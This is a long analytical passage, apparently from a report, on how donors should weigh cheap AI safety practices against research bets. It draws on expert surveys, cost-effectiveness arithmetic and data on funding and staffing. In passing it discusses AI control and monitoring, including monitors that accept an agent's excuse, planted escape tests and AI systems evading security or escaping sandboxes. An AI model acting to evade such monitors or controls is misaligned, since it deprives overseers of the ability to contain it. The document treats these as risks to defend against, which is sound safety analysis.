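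Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking how much. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. Between rounds, panellists could see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The worst level, catastrophe, meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

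The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities over five years at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and at about 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". The estimate for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points, to 9%.

A fall from 21.5% to 12% is a relative cut of 44%, but the estimates don't show whether access logs and rate limits could achieve it. The panellists read only that organisations and governments would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. One panellist may have pictured better logs, while another pictured strict licensing laws or a large research programme. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but they kept the description short so that specific figures would not sway the answers. They also did not ask which mitigations would work.

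The expected severity of each of the 24 risks fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The risks included inequality and environmental harm, which rate limits would not reduce. The panellists may have lowered their ratings across the board partly because someone was making an effort.

Forecasts are more useful when the questions name specific safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, the experts' forecasts fell back to about 0.3% when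 they assumed measures including safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. This result still doesn't separate the effect of low-cost practices from that of research, because good model safeguards came out of research and the firms that sell DNA are the ones that would screen orders.

### Importance and effort

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 515 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research. Of these, 53 responded, each rating only the areas they knew. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the O'Brien who worked on the biology filter.)

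The specialists rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed with two statements. The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers.

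| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Continuous monitoring, threat detection and incident response | 3.86 | 3.71 | 14.33 | 33 |
| Auditing and filtering training data | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 38 |
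| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

The practices and the research bets are mixed together across the scale. Debate and continuous monitoring score almost the same, and applied interpretability scores higher than data filtering. The scores divide more clearly between applied work, which did well, and theory, which mostly did badly.

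The specialists were judging whether $10 million would noticeably advance the field, which may explain why they rated access control low even though any company can buy it. Protecting a leading developer against determined attackers probably takes much more than $10 million. The rating has little bearing on whether a hospital should spend $10,000 restricting what its AI agent can open.

The ranks are also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Only four people rated access control, and one more point for tractability from one of them would have moved it from 44th to 34th. Multiplying the scores treats a 4 as twice as good as a 2, although "agree" isn't twice "disagree" in any clear sense. Averages can hide sharp disagreement. The specialists largely agreed about monitoring agents, but of the low-agreement areas that O'Brien and colleagues list, they disagreed most about building verifiable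 AI systems.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, put effort directly into their calculation. Their study was a joint project of RAND, a US research organisation, and the testing firm Irregular. Fourteen workshop participants scored the importance of 68 possible projects, seven other experts scored the effort each would take, and the researchers counted the serious projects already under way. They then calculated

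$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{importance}}{\text{effort} \times (\text{existing projects} + 1)}$$

The last term assumes that all projects with the same goal contribute equally, so if there are ten, each gets credit for a tenth of the result. "Effort" includes organisational difficulty as well as money, so these scores cannot be converted into dollars.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
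|---|---|---|
| Public library of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Methods for assessing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Recommendations for sharing incident reports | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Organisations for sharing incident information | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Provable limits on what AI can do | 35.20 | 0.03 |

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the most cost-effective priorities as foundational, such as shared resources and incident response practices. The most important priorities tended to need large institutions, government action or deep technical research, and many were also among the hardest to carry out.

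Of all the results in the four studies, the third and last rows come closest to directly comparing a practice with a research bet. The experts thought incident reporting and provable limits were about equally important, but incident reporting was rated about 20 times as cost-effective. However, that project consists only of writing recommendations, which costs little, and most of the work is getting companies to follow them. Setting up organisations to share the information scored 0.08, about three times as much as provable limits.

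Effort accounts for most of the spread in the scores. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives an effort figure of about 4 for the library and more than 1,000 for provable limits, while importance differs only about fivefold across the table. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how seven people judged effort.

The importance scores are also sensitive to individual ratings, because Gekker and colleagues counted a top rating of 5 as 100 points and a 4 as only 10. For a project scored by all 14 participants, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would add 6.4 points. The project ranked most important scored fewer than 12 points higher than the tenth.

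### Who answered, and how far to trust them

Some of the studies included few people who would have to run these measures. Only 7.9% of respondents to Uuk and colleagues' survey worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. Most of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents were computer scientists and machine learning researchers, who may have favoured their own fields. Some of Saeri and colleagues' panellists nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried about those risks than most.

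*AI Security Priorities* recommends security assessments and adversarial testing, which Irregular sells, and Irregular staff helped design the method. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The recommendations may still be right, but a funder should want support for them from someone who isn't selling the services.

Even a disinterested expert's opinion is a prediction that can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether AI models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer to the results than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the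 chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028.

Some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues in 2024 worried that filtering training data would be labour-intensive and might damage a model's general abilities. But the biology filter from 2025 was cheap to run and did no apparent damage to general abilities. Expert opinion can also be too favourable. The hospital studies support incident reporting much less strongly than these experts did.

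### A worked comparison

A calculation at least shows which assumptions matter. The expected fall in risk per $1 million is

$$V = \frac{R\,p\,c}{C}$$

where *R* is the chance of a catastrophe, *p* is the chance that the measure works, *c* is the share of the risk that it removes if it works, and *C* is its cost in millions of dollars. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. This figure and all the others in the table are invented.

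| | Low-cost practice | Research bet |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 million | $50 million |
| Chance of working | 80% | 5% |
| Relative cut in risk if it works | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cut in risk | 0.08 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Expected cut per $1 million | 0.016 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |

The practice is 16 times as good per dollar as the bet. For the bet to match it at the same price, its chance of working multiplied by its relative cut must reach 0.08, compared with 0.005 in the table. A 20% chance of a 40% cut would be enough.

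A 5% chance of success would not be enough at this price, even if success removed the risk completely. The chance would have to be at least 8%, or the cost no more than about $31 million. A funder who hears that a project is unlikely to succeed but has an enormous payoff should therefore ask how likely success is and how much the project costs, because the payoff cannot exceed the value of removing the whole risk.

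The 10% risk doesn't affect the comparison because it multiplies both sides. Two funders who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 50% should rank the options in the same order, though they may disagree about whether either is worth funding. This assumes that both options address the same risk and that their relative effects are the same under either estimate.

The least supported figure is the 1% cut in the chance of a catastrophe attributed to the practice. If the true cut is about 0.06%, the practice and the research bet are equally good. The evidence on practices concerns stolen accounts, forwarded messages and blocked commands, and nobody knows how much a fall in those reduces the chance of a catastrophe. No experiment could distinguish a 1% cut from a 0.06% cut in the chance of an event that has never happened. With the invented figures used to illustrate hits-based giving, research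 came out twice as good as the practice, and those figures were no less plausible than these.

### Changing the inputs

Suppose the practice reduces only accidents and misuse, while the bet reduces only misalignment. If misalignment makes up half of the total risk, both lose half their value and the practice keeps its 16-fold lead. If misalignment makes up 80%, the lead shrinks to fourfold, and at about 94% it disappears. Wentworth could therefore accept every other number in the table and still choose the bet, if he put misalignment's share above 94%. Assuming that the practice does nothing about misalignment is harsh, though, since a few added instructions and other low-cost measures greatly reduced misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

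The practice also loses its lead if there is a 94% chance the company would have paid for it anyway, assuming nobody else would pay for the bet.

Returns usually fall as spending rises. If each further $5 million spent on the practice achieves half as much as the last, the cut per $1 million falls from 0.016 percentage points to 0.008, 0.004 and 0.002. The fifth $5 million would achieve 0.001, the same as the bet. A funder with $70 million would therefore do best to put $20 million into the practice and $50 million into the bet. Research would get 71% of the money, even though the first $5 million spent on the practice achieves 16 times as much per dollar. Foundations with different budgets could therefore agree on every figure and still divide their money very differently.

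Timing can favor either side. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years and the research takes five, half of the risk has passed before anyone can use the results, and the bet's value falls to 0.0005 percentage points per $1 million. But practices may become less effective as models improve, as the UK institute's tests of monitoring suggest. If three-quarters of the risk lies in the second five years, when the practice no longer works and the research does, the practice is worth 0.004 percentage points per $1 million and the bet 0.00075. The practice's advantage then falls from sixteenfold to about fivefold.

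### Layers that fail together

The calculation treats each measure separately, but companies use several at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes (conditions under which a technique may not provide safety) to see how much the failure modes overlap from one technique to another.

For two layers that each miss a share *m* of dangerous events, the share that gets past both is

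$$P = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both layers always miss the same events. If each layer misses 10%, then 1% of events get past both when *ρ* is 0. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles this to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Anthropic's test of permission requests is one of the few to measure this effect. If the human testers and the automated check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, but they caught 6. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would have overestimated how much human approval added.

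A weakness shared by all the layers also limits how far adding layers can reduce the risk. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous events would together let through one in a thousand. But if some trick defeats all three in 2% of cases, at least 2% will get through however many similar layers the company adds. OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness of this kind in July.

Combining layers that work in different ways is therefore better. Two AI monitors built on the same model may accept the same excuse, whereas a network restriction applies regardless of what an agent says. A research-based probe would add most where it catches events that the logs and sandboxes miss. If cheaper controls already block half of what a successful probe would stop, the cut it adds falls from 40% to 20%, and the chance of success it needs to break even doubles from 20% to 40%.

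A practice is also worth less when it overlaps with those already in place. A company that already has a strong sandbox and a good monitor may gain little from a second monitor, however little it costs.

### Paying to find out

A funder doesn't have to commit all $50 million at once. Suppose the first $5 million pays for a pilot that exposes nine in ten of the projects that would fail and never rejects one that would succeed. The funder then goes on to spend the other $45 million only 14.5% of the time:

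$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.145$$

The average cost falls to about $11.5 million and the expected benefit stays the same, so the bet's value rises from 0.001 to 0.0043 percentage points per $1 million. A 5% chance of success can now be enough if success would cut the risk by about 37%.

This arithmetic supports Karnofsky's preference for projects whose success people can check early. It helps much less with the problem Wentworth's Carol faced, where early results show little. If the pilot exposes only half the failures, the bet's value is 0.0017.

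Two changes together can reverse the ranking even when neither does so alone. If misalignment makes up 80% of the risk and the practice does nothing about it, the practice is worth 0.0032. The bet is worth 0.0008 without a pilot, but the better pilot raises that to 0.0035, slightly more than the practice.

Failed research can also save money. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders gave other teams a reason to spend less on them. If a failed $50 million programme stopped others from spending $20 million on the same idea, the average net cost would be $31 million and the bet's value would rise to 0.0016.

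Testing a practice is worthwhile when the result could change what a funder does. Suppose the practice cuts the risk by only 0.1% instead of 1%. The first $5 million spent on it would be worth 0.0016, still slightly better than the original bet, so the test would not change the decision to spend it. But the second $5 million would be worth only 0.0008, so the funder should stop after the first instead of spending $20 million. Planted escapes cannot directly measure how much a monitor cuts catastrophic risk, but a monitor that misses nearly all of them probably does not reduce that risk much. If a $500,000 test revealed this, the funder could spend $15 million elsewhere.

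## Where money and researchers go, and why

In the worked comparison, the low-cost practice lost its lead once the chance that the company would have paid for it anyway reached 94%. Whether the practices are underfunded therefore matters about as much as how well they work. The evidence is mostly paper counts, staff estimates and grant lists, none of which show how many companies keep adequate logs.

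### What researchers publish

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, leaving out NeurIPS 2026. An AI model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The model then put each safety paper into one of 17 areas, of which these are a selection:

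| Area | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Control (limiting the harm an uncooperative model can do) | 9 | 0.4% |

The line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness is unclear, and a model given only abstracts will misclassify some papers. Because safety papers are rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, about 535 of the 2,328 papers labelled safety would be mistakes, or nearly a quarter. Even if half of the interpretability papers didn't belong in that category, though, it would still have six times as many papers as monitoring.

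The bigger problem is that papers are a poor measure of practice. None of the 17 areas is access logging, rate limits or incident reporting. An engineer who caps requests at sixty a minute has nothing to submit to a conference, because conferences select for new results and the practice is old. A count of papers will therefore tend to miss such measures, however widely they are used.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six US universities. Company research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployment, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or persuasion. This is decent evidence that researchers neglect what happens after release, but the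 figures don't measure how much research covers safety measures such as logging.

### Who works on what

A 2025 list of AI safety organisations adds up to about 620 full-time staff in technical work and 490 in policy and other non-technical work. The count is probably too low. The list includes only 85 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, and it has 10 staff at one university centre where a researcher there put the number at about 18.

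Estimates by research area are even rougher. In one set from 2025, 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering models, at least 100 on safeguards such as filters, 10 to 50 on data filtering and 5 to 50 on control.

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving looked at the security of AI infrastructure, which includes protecting model weights and stopping an AI system from running where it shouldn't. She estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced this work as it bears on existential risk, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. Her figures for particular tasks, including some outside that core, vary a great deal:

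| Task | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
| Measuring AI hacking ability, and setting decoys for AI agents | 70–80 |
| Filtering and tracing training data, and studying sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Permissions and identities for AI agents, and monitoring them inside AI companies | 5–15 |
| Incident reporting frameworks and related research | 5–10 |
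| Monitoring networks and computing inside AI companies, response plans, secure logs of misbehaviour | 1–5 |

The count of five people in the last row would leave out most of the security staff who run AI companies' ordinary logs. Few people seem to be working out how to log and contain an AI system that is trying to evade those controls. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow. She listed organisations, guessed how many people at each worked on relevant projects, and says she probably missed work that isn't public.

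### What funders pay for

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. The organization expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main charitable funders. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher because it includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

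| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical research, security, policy, training |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
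| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Restrictions on AI, safety specifications, hardware controls |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

With six smaller funders included, total funding rises from about $570 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

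Most of the largest grants go to research. In 2025, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical safety research with a budget of roughly $40 million. In 2026, it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Redwood's work on control is the closest of these to the low-cost practices because it concerns safeguards that keep working when a model tries to subvert them.

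Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that the whole field was underfunded, partly because philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change. The article was an appeal to donors, and its comparison doesn't show that another dollar would do more good in AI safety. The ratio also quickly became outdated. Climate giving in 2023, at $9–15 billion, was only five to eight times Manifund's total for AI safety in 2026.

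Most of the money for low-cost safety measures comes from sources other than charitable grants. AI companies employ the people who run filters, answer alerts and close accounts, and rarely publish what this costs. Governments have budgeted about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and its research programmes and $36.5 million for Canada's institute, though the institutes have not yet spent all of it. Four start-ups that sell security for AI systems (Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera) raised about $220 million from investors, who presumably expect companies to pay for monitoring.

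Interpretability shows how badly a partial record can mislead. One database of grants contains only about $1 million for it. An area's papers can be compared with what its grants would predict:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{papers in the area}}{\text{grants to the area} \times \text{average papers per grant dollar}}$$

Interpretability draws about 37 times as many papers as its recorded grants would predict. If it had actually received $38 million, there would be almost no gap. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million from investors, and several AI companies fund their own interpretability teams. Researchers may well be unusually fond of interpretability, but unrecorded funding could explain most of the gap.

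Foundations also influence research topics less than one might expect from their budgets. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be checked in the conference count, only 150 had a recorded link to a safety organisation or funder.

### Who bears the harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of them fall on third parties. A measure that costs *C* and prevents harm worth *B* is worth having if *B* is greater than *C*. A company thinking only of profit will buy it if

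$$sB > C$$

where *s* is the share of the harm that would have reached the company through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. Suppose a measure prevents $5 million of fraud and *s* is 5%. The company saves $250,000, so it would refuse to spend $1 million on the measure even though the public would gain five times that. But it would happily spend $100,000.

Harm to outsiders therefore explains the neglect of expensive measures better than the neglect of cheap ones. For a company to turn down a $10,000 measure that prevents $5 million of harm, it would have to bear less than 0.2% of that harm. Such a small share is believable for an untraceable scam, but much less so when an agent deletes a paying customer's files.

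Companies also have too little financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because they can't lose more than they have. A company worth $10 billion loses $10 billion whether an accident does $10 billion or $100 billion in damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that many AI companies are start-ups running enormous losses, and argues that the struggle to survive pushes their care about extreme risks further below the efficient level. A company that expects to run out of cash next year has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster five years away.

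### What competition does

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the share of any disaster that falls on others, and competition with rivals. It builds on economists' models of patent races from around 1980. It also describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards a rising safety threshold. The firms race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

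These models concern speed, which most of the low-cost measures hardly affect. Turning on logging, for example, delays a release by less than a day. Competition better explains why a developer would shorten a test, or let an agent run without asking permission by default, than why it would leave logging off.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several rival businesses that build products on it. The rivals generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. If real markets work like this, a donor should worry more about the suppliers than about the businesses that use their models. The result is theoretical, though, and the most profitable amount of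 safety for an industry could be well below what the public would want.

### Successes nobody sees

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders of new safety projects warns that they will spend years on an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure: avoiding a catastrophe". Managers have the same trouble with smaller risks. Suppose a practice cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. Over five years, a company has a 95% chance of no incident with the practice and a 90% chance without it. A manager who cancelled the practice could very probably report five years without an incident and some money saved.

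Research has this problem too, since nobody will see the catastrophe that an interpretability tool averted. But a research team can at least publish a paper, which helps its members get jobs and gives its funder results to report. The conference figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they don't show what the same researchers would have done if routine work had earned as much credit.

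Strauss and colleagues put more weight on commercial incentives and closed data. A company that studies the harm its own product does may lose sales or attract regulators. Their example is Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, which covered people using the company's app but not its business customers' traffic.

If commercial caution fully explained why deployment gets so little study, universities would study it far more than companies do, but the shares are 6% for universities and 4% for companies. Strauss and colleagues can reply that universities lack the data, since companies hold the usage logs and incident reports. Giving a few academic groups proper access would be a fair test. If they still wrote about interpretability instead, the way academia awards credit would be the more likely cause.

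### Whose job it is

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, says there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns". It notes that aviation has incident investigators, medicine has disease surveillance and finance has independent auditors, while people are only now starting to build the equivalents for AI.

Responsibility for safety is particularly unclear when one company builds a model and another deploys it. According to Strauss and colleagues, many of the safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when another business connects to the model directly, and there is little or no published research on how widely those businesses add their own. The developer can tell these businesses that safety is up to them, while they assume the developer has dealt with it.

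Funders may leave these practices alone because they expect companies to pay for them. That would be sensible for a company's own rate limits, and Project Tailwind does ask for work that markets won't provide. But it doesn't explain the gaps in shared work, because the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has been asking for proposals. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team, listed a sturdier system for tracking incidents and new tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in real-world use among its "massive gaps". He blamed a shortage of promising applications and said some work on these was already under way, but on too small a scale.

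### Whether money is what is missing

A May 2026 post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that most of this money is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year.

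The blogger Scott Alexander, who has judged grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why the money should sit in an account when he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some organisations want to depend less on one donor, that some of their extra plans fall below the funder's bar, and that others are still waiting for someone to review them. Only the last reason supports the claim that staff time is short. An outside donor could help with the first by giving money.

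According to Manifund's figures, some AI safety funders have few staff for the amount of money they grant. Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI safety for $1 billion of grants, or $13 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named staff for an expected $250 million, or $83 million per person.

This shortage may work against low-cost practices because they need only small grants. Suppose a grantmaker needs 50 hours to investigate any proposal. The grantmaker then gives out $400,000 per hour of work on a $20 million grant, but only $4,000 per hour on a $200,000 grant. When time is scarcer than money, the small grant has to do 100 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time. Large grants surely take longer to investigate, so the real disadvantage is smaller, but it could still lead a grantmaker to reject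 a good proposal for a logging tool.

Other funders specialise in small grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. Its fastest grant decisions take five days on average. These grants mostly suit individuals and new projects, so they could fund a prototype more easily than software that hundreds of companies rely on.

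Inside companies, the obstacle may be a lack of authority. A rule like the one OpenAI adopted after its staff let the June test continue costs almost no money, but someone senior has to impose it and accept the delays.

Some of the practices are also harder to staff than their budgets suggest. Chaver considers experienced security engineers from leading AI companies, large cloud providers and national security work to be the scarcest people. A project that needs two of them for six months may be very hard to staff even though its budget is small. She acknowledges the view that cost could make parts of this work intractable, and the broader objection that a superintelligent system would evade any security.

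Chaver doesn't recommend red-teaming, tests of AI hacking ability or the defence of critical infrastructure as top priorities, because they are already relatively well funded, staffed and publicised. A shortage of money is most plausible for work that many organisations would share, and least plausible inside the large AI companies.

### What a donor can add

Companies and their customers will pay to protect their own revenue and files. Insurers can demand better practice from both, but only for losses they cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the accident costs $500 million or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Regulators can compel everyone to take precautions, but only after someone has worked out what to require and how to check it.

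That leaves donors to fund work with no natural buyer, such as public evidence and scrutiny that companies would rather avoid. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now use on models before release, and for Epoch's data on AI trends, which it says companies have little commercial incentive to produce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories, in which rivals would help inspect one another under independent supervision. They would look for security risks before release, such as leaks and escapes from sandboxes. The prize is too small to tempt a company with billions in revenue, so it will probably work only if some companies already partly want to be inspected.

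A donor's own interests matter for this kind of work. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that used the foundation's money to rank companies' safety practices would face questions about its independence, even if the ranking were careful.

Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have structured access to data from AI systems in use, and think companies will probably need legal protection before they share it. A foundation could pay for the software and the researchers' salaries, but it can't force companies to open their records, so companies or lawmakers would have to provide the access.

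### Shared tools or one company's compliance

The best precedent for funding shared work is a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. According to Chaver, the report became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another think tank, IAPS, promoted verifying the location of AI chips, which the US government's AI Action Plan later included and Nvidia developed as a feature. However, citing a standard in a policy is easier than meeting it, and people tend to remember the successes.

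Suppose a donor has $2 million for better logs. It could pay for a free logging tool, or give ten companies $200,000 each to meet their own obligations. The figures are invented:

| | Shared tool | Grants to ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that use the money or the tool | 50 | 10 |
| Share that would have done as well anyway | 50% | 80% |
| Organisations with better logs as a result | 25 | 2 |
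| Cost for each of these | $80,000 | $1 million |

The tool would do as well as the grants even if only four organisations adopted it. If nobody adopts it, the whole $2 million is wasted. Somebody also has to maintain the tool after the grant ends.

Chaver sees adoption as the problem. Policy groups produce plenty of proposals, but few organisations outside the AI companies turn them into working products, and few technical standards are ready for legislators to use. A donor could therefore achieve more by paying engineers to finish an existing proposal, with a couple of AI companies testing it during development, than by commissioning another report. Start-ups can do some of this work because they must win customers to survive, but today's customers may want much weaker protection than a dangerous model would need.

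It can still make sense for a donor to pay for one organisation's compliance, for example when a small hospital can't afford adequate logs, or when a company agrees to try a new practice and publish what went wrong. A large AI company can afford its own ordinary logs, and if a donor paid for them, other companies might put off their own logging in the hope of getting a grant too.
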